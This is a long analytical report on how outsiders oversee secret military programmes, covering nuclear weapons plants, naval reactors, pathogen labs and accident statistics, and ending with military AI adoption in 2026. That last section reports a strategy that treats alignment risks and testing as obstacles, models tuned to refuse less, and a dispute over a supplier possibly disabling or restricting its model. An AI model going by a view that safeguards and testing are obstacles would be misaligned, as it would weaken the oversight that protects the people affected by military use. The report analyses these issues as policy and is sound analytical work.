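| Who decides what the Board needs | The department may refuse requests outside the Board's legal authority | The law leaves that judgement to the Board |
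| Draft safety rules | The Board may review only rules now in force, and drafts are confidential | The law forbids the Board to publish confidential drafts, so it must be entitled to see them |
| Nuclear weapons | Weapon safety is not the Board's business | The same clause gives the Board any weapons information it needs to oversee the plants |
| Other buildings | Many buildings at these sites are not defence nuclear facilities | Removing material about them can hide hazards to the buildings that are |

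McConnell and Sosson also argued that the department, as owner and operator, has wider duties than the Board, including the security of its information, and must protect the president's right to confidential advice. They were right that the Board only advises and that its remit is limited. But the Board has the better case on the main questions, because the department made the same claims about access and drafts in 2018 and Congress changed the law in response. The department's strongest argument concerns buildings that have nothing to do with defence or nuclear material, but officials at the Nevada site used that argument to justify blacking out parts of safety reports that the Board had long received complete.

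By July the department had explicitly refused eight requests. Lee told Congress these were the most significant access problems in the Board's history. The Board had been unable to review electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send current into a weapon. NNSA had paused its help in March while it considered whether the review was within the Board's authority. NNSA also refused to hand over the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex, saying the reviews were for internal use.

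Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* reports that the Board has also stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it works with the department to review sensitive documents. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the dispute was still going on in Nevada in November. By Sosson's count, the department still typically gives the Board more than 3,000 documents a year, but that total is little evidence of effective oversight if the department chooses which documents to leave out.

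### Rewriting the rules

The Board lost access to drafts while the department was rewriting many of its safety rules. The best-documented changes concern experimental commercial reactors, which the Board does not oversee. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to approve at least three of these reactors, with the goal of running them by 4 July 2026. The department can authorise them itself, so they do not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

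Brumfiel (2026) obtained more than a dozen of the new orders for *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*. Officials had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, and shared the shortened orders with the companies but not the public. They condensed seven security directives totalling more than 500 pages into one of 23 pages. They also dropped the requirement for a named engineer to understand each critical safety system, and changed some bans on radioactive discharges into advice.

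They also removed the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle, which requires operators to keep radiation doses below the legal limit wherever they reasonably can. The department planned to remove it from the rules that protect workers at weapons plants too. *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections* (2025), by the campaign group NukeWatch, quotes a memo proposing to remove ALARA from all of the department's directives and regulations. The Board asked for the draft changes but did not get them.

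The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said dropping ALARA would reduce the economic and operational burden on nuclear energy and follow the scientific evidence. The department says the new orders speed up its reviews while maintaining safety and security. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office until 2024, told Brumfiel that operators have often applied ALARA too strictly and that it is worth reconsidering, but she called the environmental changes a clear loosening that the public should have had a chance to discuss. Christopher Hanson, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, doubted that shorter rules would save time, because companies use detailed rules to work out how to comply. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought the cuts put safety at risk.

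Officials could rewrite the orders privately because federal law requires public notice for regulations but not for a department's internal orders. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that the department published them in February, a month after Brumfiel's story. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wants to drop ALARA, but it made its proposal public before adopting it, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The two bodies may end up with similar rules, but a physicist who thinks the commission's change is a mistake can say so before it takes effect.

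### Naval Reactors and the British bases

Neither the Board nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's reactors. Naval Reactors asks the commission to review new reactor designs but does not have to follow its advice. It also publishes yearly figures for workers' radiation doses and for discharges. Outside regulation therefore cannot explain its safety record, but its unusual leadership makes it a risky precedent for exempting other programmes.

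Britain splits oversight of military nuclear safety between civilian and military regulators. The civilian Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses the factories that make warheads and most of the yards that build and refit submarines. At the naval bases in Scotland, the main nuclear safety regulator is the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, part of the Ministry of Defence. It can forbid an activity, but its staff and the people they regulate ultimately answer to the same minister. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency cannot enforce radioactive waste law against the ministry, so it relies on the ministry's promise to meet equivalent standards.

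In August 2025 the Scottish news site The Ferret and the *Guardian* published the agency's files on Coulport, where the Navy stores its warheads. Water pipes had burst there repeatedly. In August 2019 water flooded an area where staff service warheads. The water picked up low levels of tritium and ran through an open drain into Loch Long. The agency said there was too little tritium to harm anyone. It blamed poor maintenance and found that up to half of the components were past their design life. The ministry promised 23 improvements in 2020, but two more pipes burst in 2021.

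The journalists had spent six years trying to get the files. The ministry objected on grounds of national security, but Scotland's information commissioner ruled that releasing most of them would threaten reputations rather than national security. The same summer, ministers told Parliament, without giving details, that an incident at the nearby Faslane submarine base earlier that year fell into the most serious category, which covers an actual release of radioactivity or a high potential for one.

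The internal regulator may well have known about all this and pressed for repairs. Outsiders cannot tell, because the ministry stopped publishing its annual reports in 2017. Freedom of information requests are a slow substitute. Pashby (2026), in *WhatDoTheyKnow provides proof it sent Freedom Of Information request to AWE*, describes an official finding that Britain's warhead manufacturer had not answered a request.

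### Pathogen laboratories

US Army laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must register with a civilian federal programme, run by the CDC and the agriculture department, which can inspect them without notice and stop their work.

The programme missed a serious fault at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah. Dugway irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then sent them to other laboratories for research. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found that some of the supposedly dead spores it had received would grow. Investigators discovered that Dugway had been shipping live anthrax for more than ten years, and that nearly 200 laboratories had received it, directly or through others. Nobody fell ill, though some people took antibiotics as a precaution.

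Dugway's staff had tested only a small sample of each batch for survivors. Testing a twentieth of a batch that contained ten live spores would miss all ten about 60% of the time. The rules did not cover spores that a laboratory had declared dead, so an inspector could check the locks and training records at Dugway without ever examining the step that failed. The CDC was poorly placed to criticise, because a year earlier it had exposed dozens of its own staff to anthrax that might have been alive. Congress's auditors later found that the inspection programme was not fully independent, partly because the two agencies that run it also run laboratories that it regulates.

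Four years after the Dugway discovery, the CDC did use its power over the Army. In 2018 a flood damaged the steam plant that sterilised waste water at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, so the institute switched to chemicals. In June 2019 inspectors found that the new system did not work reliably and that some staff were not following safety procedures. In July the CDC suspended the institute's registration, which stopped its research on the most dangerous pathogens. Some work resumed in November, and the CDC lifted the rest of the suspension the following March.

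The institute had to fix the faults before it could resume work, so the Army could not overrule the CDC or wait for it to lose interest. The CDC was less open with the public. At first it declined to explain the suspension, citing national security, and many details came out only through later document requests.

### What Congress, inspectors general and auditors can see

Members of Congress do not need a security clearance, but their staff do. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about a new special access programme 30 days before it starts. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary may brief only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. These politicians may have nobody cleared to help them judge a technical claim. They can cut a programme's budget, but they are unlikely to notice an engineering fault such as a misplaced valve.

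Inspectors general investigate government departments from within. Their investigators have security clearances and broad access, but the defence secretary may block an inquiry on national security grounds if he explains the decision to Congress. The intelligence agencies' inspector general reports twice a year. The director of national intelligence must pass each report to Congress's intelligence committees within 30 days and may add comments (IC OIG, 2026). A president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those for defence and energy, without giving Congress the notice the law requires.

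GAO, Congress's auditor, also has cleared staff and can examine most military programmes, as it did with the Osprey. It can sue an agency for records, but not for records on activities the president designates as foreign intelligence. Its auditors are good at finding overdue repairs and unclear responsibilities. But they usually come when Congress asks, and do not watch daily work as resident inspectors do.

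### Lawful routes for a cleared whistleblower

A cleared engineer who gives a newspaper secret evidence of a hazard may go to prison, even if the hazard is real. Members of the armed forces can lawfully take a concern to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and the law forbids their superiors to punish them for it. Anyone reporting a concern must send classified details through a secure channel to someone cleared to receive them.

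Intelligence staff have a narrower route. Under a 1998 law they can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. A whistleblower who wants to approach a committee directly must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions for secure contact. An agency head can obstruct this process. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump for weeks after the inspector general found it credible and urgent.

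Losing a clearance can end an engineer's career in secret work. Since 2012, presidential orders and laws have banned agencies from revoking clearances in retaliation, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that outside bodies generally may not review the merits of clearance decisions. Appeals therefore stay mostly within the executive branch.

Weapons plant workers can also take safety concerns to the Board. After workers complained about how Pantex checked the quality of parts that protect nuclear explosives during assembly, the Board investigated and identified 19 possible improvements. It asked the department to respond by 15 April 2026 but had received no reply by July.

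### Withholding nuclear inspection grades

The US military used to announce whether a nuclear weapons unit had passed its regular inspection, while keeping the details secret. In August 2013, the public learned within days that the missile wing at Malmstrom had failed one. The Associated Press reported in July 2017 that the Pentagon had stopped releasing even the overall grades. The Pentagon said this was to keep adversaries from learning about weaknesses.

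A failing grade might reveal that one base is temporarily vulnerable. The Pentagon could have dealt with this by publishing grades six months late, or only after a second inspection. Congress and the public can see from a run of failures that something needs attention, while an enemy can't work out from a bare "pass" or "fail" which procedure went wrong. Commanders and cleared members of Congress can still see the results, but they now face less pressure to act on them.

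### Testing an overseer

Six properties largely determine whether somebody outside a secret programme can oversee it. The three bodies below have different gaps.

| | The Board (US weapons plants) | Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (British bases) | CDC (US Army pathogen laboratories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Yes, granted by the department it oversees | Yes | Yes where needed, though most of the work is unclassified |
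| Expertise | Strong staff, one member out of five | Strong, from a small pool of specialists | Strong, but it missed Dugway |
| Access | Broad in law, restricted in practice since 2026 | Broad | Broad, including unannounced visits |
| Independent appointment | President and Senate, who can leave seats empty | No, part of the ministry | Yes, under a different department |
| Power to stop work | No | Yes, within the ministry | Yes |
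| Freedom to publish | Yes in law, but many reports suspended | The ministry decides | Partial |

The power to stop work also helps protect inspectors' access. A laboratory that needs the CDC's approval has to produce its records or stay shut, so a delay hurts the laboratory. When the energy department delays an answer to the Board, the work continues and the Board's advice arrives too late, as it did at the underground laboratory in Nevada. A government that fears a cautious inspector will block an urgent military project could let a minister overrule a stop order, provided the minister does so in writing and tells a committee of the legislature.

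An assessor can check most of these properties from ordinary records. The overseer should have a log of every request for information, with the date of each answer or refusal. The assessor should ask who can revoke the inspectors' clearances, which compartments they may not enter, and what happens when a member's term ends with no successor. If the overseer has the power to stop work, the assessor should find out when it last did so and who decided work could restart. The assessor should also compare an inspector's draft with the published version and ask who made the cuts.

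## Judging from the record whether military programmes are safer

When outsiders cannot inspect a programme, its accident record may be the only evidence they have. Naval Reactors, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), reports that it has never had a reactor accident and that its record surpasses those of "any other national or international nuclear program". Judging how much a count of zero can prove takes some arithmetic.

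### The rule of three

Suppose every reactor has the same small chance p of an accident in each year it operates. The chance of no accident in N reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) is then (1 − p)^N. This chance falls as p rises. For small p, it reaches 5% when p is very close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a programme has had no accidents in N reactor-years, its accident rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a serious adverse event with a new operation. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can claim only that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

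In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board credited the Navy with more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, which puts the accident rate below about one in 1,800 per reactor-year. *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, from the US military's news service DVIDS, gives a newer total of more than 7,700 reactor-years from 273 reactors. That lowers the limit to about one in 2,570. Civilian designers in the United States work to a core damage target of one in 10,000. To demonstrate that rate from experience alone, the Navy would need 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, which would take about 230 more years with its present 97 reactors.

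### Naval and commercial reactors

The American commercial fleet is about the same size, with 94 operable reactors according to the World Nuclear Association's *United States*. It has run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and had one core melt, at Three Mile Island in 1979. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls it the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, though the small releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health. (Some fuel also melted in 1966 at Fermi 1, a small experimental breeder reactor near Detroit. Leaving it out favours the commercial side.)

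The Navy's clean record does not rule out an accident rate of one in 2,570 reactor-years, almost twice the commercial rate of one melt in 5,000. But this compares a pessimistic 95% limit for the Navy with a best estimate for the power companies. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule of three to compare risks may mix methods in this way. The 95% limit for a fleet with one accident in 5,000 reactor-years is about one in 1,050, which is a higher rate than the Navy's limit.

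A fairer test is to assume that both fleets have the same accident rate and ask whether the actual record would be surprising. The commercial fleet has about 39% of the combined reactor-years, so a single accident would have had a 39% chance of happening there, which is unsurprising. The probability would fall below 5% only if the commercial fleet had had at least four meltdowns and the Navy none. Including civilian power reactors worldwide barely changes the result. They have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If naval and civilian rates were equal, there would still be a 38% chance of all three happening on the civilian side.

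Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to relying on the rule of three when other information exists. They would start from a prior estimate and update it, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Because the Navy's record has no accidents to count, the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. An analyst who gave the commercial record full weight as a starting point and added the Navy's accident-free years would estimate one accident in about 12,700 reactor-years. Analysts who tried to start from no information at all could get one in 7,700 or one in 15,400, depending on which standard formula for ignorance they chose.

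A reactor-year also represents a different exposure to risk in a submarine than in a power station. Submarine reactors are far smaller, seldom run at full power and are often shut down in port, so they have less heat to remove when something goes wrong.

The choice of programme also affects the comparison, because people study Naval Reactors for its good record. The US Army ran a handful of small reactors from the 1950s to the 1970s, for well under 100 reactor-years in all. In January 1961 one of them, SL-1 in Idaho, exploded when an operator pulled the central control rod too far out by hand, killing all three men on duty. Counting both services, American military reactors have had one destructive accident in about 7,800 reactor-years. A single accident is too few to distinguish that rate from one in 5,000.

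### Accidents that stay hidden

All this assumes that an accident would have become public. If each accident becomes public only with probability r, a public record with no accidents over N reactor-years puts the true rate below 3/(rN). With r = 0.5, the Navy's limit rises from one in 2,570 to one in 1,280. A fleet at that limit would have had about six accidents by now, with a 5% chance that none had become public. With r = 0.1 the limit is one in 260, and as r approaches zero the record places no useful limit on the rate.

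The value of r depends on the kind of accident. A melted core that released fuel into a harbour would be very hard to hide, because other people can sample the mud. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that past Environmental Protection Agency surveys of American harbours agreed with the Navy's own. A melt sealed inside a submarine's reactor compartment might escape public notice for a while, but the whole crew would know, the vessel would be out of service for years and hundreds of shipyard workers would deal with the damage. For the present US Navy, r is probably close to 1 for a melted core. It is lower for minor fuel damage, and much lower for a loss of cooling that the crew corrected in time.

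Outside reviewers have looked for concealment in the US naval nuclear programme. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) cites two such reviews. In 1983, the government's occupational health institute judged the chance of unreported accidents at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard "extremely small". A 14-month review by Congress's auditors, published in 1991, found that the programme's laboratories were measuring and reporting radiation doses accurately. Both reviews are decades old, and neither covered submarines at sea.

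The way a programme defines an incident can obscure its safety record as much as secrecy does. The Navy has repeatedly lowered its threshold for a "radiological incident" so that managers keep hearing about smaller faults. This is good practice, but it means that the number of incidents cannot show whether performance is improving. The Navy makes comparisons over time using a stable federal criterion, an external dose of at least 10 rem to one person, and says that no event has ever met it. But a reactor can be badly damaged without meeting this criterion, because it measures only doses to people. The reactor at Three Mile Island lost half its core, yet the highest whole-body doses to workers there were about four rem.

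The sinking of Thresher does not count as a reactor accident, because samples taken near the wreck as late as 1998 contained a little radioactive cobalt from the cooling system and nothing from the fuel. Yet in the Navy's own reconstruction, a protective reactor shutdown left the flooding submarine without propulsion and so contributed to the crew's deaths.

### Soviet submarines

Like the US Navy, the Soviet navy kept its submarine programme secret and regulated it internally, but the results were very different. These are five of the best-known reactor accidents.

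| Submarine | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| K-19 | July 1961 | A cooling leak with no backup system. The crew improvised one, and eight men died of radiation within weeks |
| K-11 | February 1965 | The reactor started up uncontrollably during refuelling |
| K-27 | May 1968 | Part of a liquid-metal-cooled core overheated and failed. Nine men reportedly died |
| K-140 | August 1968 | The reactor started up uncontrollably in a shipyard |
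| K-431 | August 1985 | The reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok, killing ten |

The Soviet Union built about 250 nuclear submarines, most with two reactors, so the two navies probably have broadly similar totals of reactor-years. If their accident rates were also equal, the chance of all five accidents happening on the Soviet side would be one in 32. The reactor-year total is a rough guess and other lists of accidents are longer, but this is stronger evidence of a real difference than any comparison between naval and civilian reactors.

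Military command, secrecy and self-regulation cannot explain the gap, because both navies had all three. Haste explains some of it, as K-19 went to sea without a backup cooling system. Failure to learn from accidents probably explains some more, since both refuelling accidents, twenty years apart, began when workers raised a reactor's lid and disturbed the control rods.

For the Soviet navy, r was close to zero for three decades, and the Soviet public heard about most of these accidents only around 1990. Anyone who had applied the rule of three to the official record in 1985 would have counted thousands of accident-free reactor-years.

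### Testing SUBSAFE

The Navy's submarine losses before and after it introduced SUBSAFE certification look much easier to interpret. Sullivan counts 16 losses outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 more submarines between mid-1963 and the end of 2026. It has lost one at sea, the uncertified Scorpion. If the old rate had continued, the probability of losing no more than one would have been below one in ten million.

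So the rate fell, but how much it fell depends heavily on the starting date. Sullivan's period begins with the small, primitive boats of the First World War and includes the whole of the Second. Between 1945 and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines: Cochino to a battery explosion, Stickleback in a collision, and Thresher. That is about one every six years. At that rate the Navy would have lost 11 more since 1963, rather than the 21 implied by Sullivan's period. If the rate had stayed constant after 1945, the probability of at least three of the four post-war losses falling in the first 18 years would be between 3% and 4%.

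Even this comparison favours SUBSAFE, because it includes the loss of Thresher, which led the Navy to create the programme. Almost any reform looks effective if the disaster that prompted it is counted among the earlier losses. Without Thresher, there are two losses before SUBSAFE and one after, a pattern that chance would produce about 12% of the time.

Sullivan also says the evidence indicates that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of Scorpion, and he may well be right. But if Scorpion does not count against the programme because it sank for some other reason, a battery explosion in 1949 should not count in the programme's favour either.

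Changes other than SUBSAFE may also have made American submarines safer. Nuclear submarines do not have to surface to run diesel engines and recharge the batteries that drive them, so they avoid much of the surface traffic and explosive gas. Navigation and sonar improved, and the fleet shrank after the Cold War. The Royal Navy has not lost a submarine at sea since HMS Affray in 1951, but the comparison is rough because it works closely with the Americans and may have borrowed their methods. What counts as a loss is also open to dispute. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to USS Miami, and the Navy scrapped it rather than pay for repairs, but the submarine never sank and SUBSAFE does not cover fire.

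SUBSAFE's rule against going to sea with unchecked pipe joints is a good idea whatever the loss figures show. The figures are consistent with the programme having a large benefit, but they are not enough to separate that benefit from the effects of other changes affecting submarines after 1945.

### Military and civilian flying

Aviation has enough accidents for proper statistics, but it is hard to find two kinds of flying similar enough to compare. The rates below are approximate, except for the Army's.

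| Kind of flying (US) | What counts | Rate per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| All military services, fiscal year 2024 | Class A mishaps | 2 |
| Army, fiscal year 2024 | Class A flight mishaps | 1.90 |
| Private and other general aviation, recent years | All accidents | 5 |
| Private and other general aviation, recent years | Fatal accidents | Just under 1 |
| Scheduled airlines, March 2009 to December 2024 | Accidents that killed a passenger | Under 0.001 |

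The military total comes from figures the Pentagon gave Senator Elizabeth Warren, which showed a 55% rise in four years. At first sight, military flying is thousands of times more dangerous than taking an airliner and about as dangerous as flying a private plane.

Military accident rates can't be reliably compared with those of private planes or airlines. A bird that wrecks a fighter's engine can cause a Class A mishap, even if nobody is hurt, because the damage exceeds $2.5 million. Serious damage to a small private plane can fall far below that threshold. Ejection seats save military crews in crashes that would kill civilians. Military pilots also fly low at night, refuel in the air, land on ships and practise combat, which airline pilots don't do. Many fly only a few hundred hours a year, so they get less practice than airline crews. Accident rates per flight hour also give an hour of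 cruising the same weight as an hour of practice landings.

Military transport aircraft are a closer match to airliners. By 2015 the world's C-17s, which are large military freighters, had flown more than three million hours with one fatal crash, or about 0.03 per 100,000 hours. That rate is much lower than for military flying in general but still far higher than for airlines, though a rate based on one accident is very uncertain. The crash happened in Alaska in 2010, when a pilot practising for an air show, a flight no airline would have scheduled, turned too steeply and ignored the stall warnings. An analyst could exclude the crash because the mission was unusual, or count it as an example of what a military organisation lets its pilots do. This choice reverses the conclusion about military safety culture, and it can't be settled statistically.

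### Sagan's search for near-accidents

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for near-accidents. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tests the optimistic high-reliability theory against the pessimistic normal accident theory. Sagan chose American nuclear forces as a case that should have supported high-reliability theory. They had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and they had never caused an accidental nuclear war. He worked out where each theory predicted trouble, then searched declassified unit histories and interviewed people who had been there. He concentrated on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the 1968 bomber crash near Thule, and false warnings of attack.

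On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm connected to alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the system wrongly, and it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

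Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a training tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the satellite with the simulated missile. Commanders learned that the report was false when no explosion occurred.

At Thule, a safeguard created a hazard. The Air Force kept a B-52 circling near the base's early-warning radar so that, if contact with the radar failed, the crew could check whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the base and a bomb had gone off, commanders would have lost both the radar and the bomber and received a signal of a nuclear explosion. This would have looked exactly like the attack that the bomber was there to confirm. In the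 conference abstract *Limits of safety*, he generalises from such cases that extra safety devices in a very complex organisation often produce "hidden common-mode failures", in which one cause defeats several protections at once.

Sagan also argued that strong group loyalty can hinder learning. High-reliability researchers had seen this loyalty as an advantage because it makes people share goals and follow procedure. Sagan thought it also encouraged people to protect their unit's reputation, distrust outside experts and keep quiet about mistakes. Officers who report a near-accident may damage their own careers. Commanders can blame an operator instead of fixing a faulty system, and secrecy stops anyone elsewhere from noticing. The training tape incident supports his argument. On 9 November 1979, seventeen years after the false alarm over Florida, simulated attack data got into the live warning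 system in Colorado, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile strike for several minutes.

### The reply from high-reliability scholars

La Porte, one of the founders of high-reliability research, answered Sagan in a 1994 journal symposium, complaining that Sagan had tested a straw man. He said that he and his colleagues had described how a few organisations worked so well, but had never promised that any organisation with the same habits would avoid accidents. They regarded the two theories as complementary. Defenders of high reliability can also point to two cases in which a second check worked. Somebody stopped the aircraft at Volk Field, and in 1979 officers checked the raw radar and satellite data and found no missiles.

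A more serious objection is that normal accident theory may be impossible to refute, because its supporters can count any disaster as confirmation and attribute any near miss to luck. Sagan accepted that the absence of accidental war fits both normal accident theory and its rival, high reliability theory, which is why he studied near-accidents.

But near-accidents do not settle whether military programmes are safer without an estimate of how likely each was to end in disaster. If there were five, and each had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, the chance of avoiding an explosion in all five was about 59%, and the country was lucky. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance, the chance of avoiding one was over 99%, and the safeguards were working. Historians can reconstruct what happened at Volk Field, but not how often an officer would have reached the runway in time in the same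 circumstances.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the same dispute in 2003 and used ideas from both theories. It thought high-reliability theory described the culture NASA needed, and feared that managers who believed accidents were inevitable might accept preventable risks. It also used normal accident theory to warn against "blind faith" in redundant warning systems, because each one adds complexity.

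That division fits most of the evidence. Normal accident theory explains Thule better, and its distrust of extra safeguards deserves more attention than armed forces usually give it. It explains the two submarine fleets less well. Both put compact reactors into crowded hulls, yet one had far more accidents, so organisation and engineering must matter a great deal. Sagan's account of loyalty and secrecy fits the Soviet navy's repeated refuelling error and the two training tapes, but it does not always hold. Naval Reactors was as loyal and closed as any organisation, yet by 2003 it had taught more than 5,000 of its people about another organisation's accident, the Challenger disaster.

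## Military and classified AI in 2026

The US defence department publishes no count of its AI accidents, so nobody can yet make this kind of comparison for military AI. At the end of 2026, outsiders rely mainly on a strategy memo, a lawsuit, an audit and officials' remarks to reporters. The armed forces clearly run frontier models (among the most capable AI models) on secret networks and want to deploy them faster, but much less is public about who checks the results.

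### Buying, adapting and training a model

A government that wants a frontier model for classified work can buy one, adapt one or train its own. These options differ in how much outsiders can learn about the model's faults.

The AI models that the US defence department buys are copies of companies' commercial products, which it runs on secret networks. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put more of their tools on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, had already described plans to run Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on classified and unclassified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*,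 reports that by September users of the Maven Smart System were trying Grok and newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Maven, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence and helps commanders follow a battle. Independent researchers can test the public version of such a model, and any flaw they find probably affects the secret copy too.

Adapting a model means training it further or changing what it refuses to do. Few details of this work are public. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for national security agencies, which refuse less often to work with classified material. Vincent also mentions "government-tuned" models on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified chatbot service. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards or add new errors. Outsiders cannot test the altered version and do not know how much of this training uses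 classified data.

There is no public evidence that any government has trained a frontier model in secret, although some people have proposed a government-run project. American plans depend heavily on commercial models, but the January 2026 strategy has a classified annex of "special initiatives", so a secret project is possible. It would probably need a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town, so the project itself would be harder to hide than any accidents that happened there.

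### Speed in the January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His six-page strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) launched seven "pace-setting projects". One develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for work ranging from campaign planning to attacks on targets. Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each project has a single leader who reports progress monthly, and its first users had to demonstrate it within six months. Hegseth also wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

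He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what its makers and users intend. In a passage on eliminating "blockers", he listed testing and certification alongside contracting and hiring. He probably counted some testing as an obstacle, because the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though it could also mean removing obstacles to testing.

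The memo also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by law. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and is also responsible for speeding up the projects. The space shuttle's managers had a similar mix of powers before the Columbia accident, whereas the Navy's submarine programme managers cannot waive safety requirements themselves.

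Hegseth asked for measures of how quickly the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not for a measure of errors or near misses. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact, so a project leader who pauses to investigate a fault may lose funding as well as time.

The case for speed is reasonable. Soldiers may die because they lack a tool that a rival army already has, and quick feedback from users is a good way to improve software that drafts letters. Hegseth wants projects in which "failure accelerates learning". That approach is much less attractive for a system that identifies targets, where a failure may kill someone or go unnoticed, but the memo sets the same pace for fighting and office work.

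### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's strategy required "any lawful use" wording in the department's AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the court opinion, describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

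The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, supplied most of the reasons. He objected to Anthropic's restrictions on Claude and to its ability to alter the model's safeguards. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which he said raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Press reports in the court record linked the questions to Palantir and the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

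The argument resembles the always/never problem with nuclear weapons. The department feared that a tool would refuse to work when commanders needed it, while the company wanted to rule out certain uses. Officials and engineers settled the nuclear problem in 1968 by setting numerical limits. Hegseth and Amodei were negotiating over contract wording, which would not have set how reliable a model must be for a given task.

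The courts have disagreed too. In August a federal court in California set aside a separate designation Hegseth had made under a narrower law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation two to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a company can create a supply chain risk without a bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

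On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Suppliers sometimes need to ask how customers use a product to spot a hazard. Sandia's engineers, for example, designed bombs without knowing that crews would leave them loaded on aircraft. If the government treats such questions as a sign of disloyalty, suppliers will ask fewer of them. The effect may be small in this case, since the judges relied mainly on Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, but the case may still discourage other companies from asking.

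On 10 September, eight days after the 180-day limit ran out, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had moved months before. Different models make different mistakes, so testers need to re-examine a system after its model changes. In the remarks that Vincent quotes, Michael said that Maven's users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he did not compare the models' error rates.

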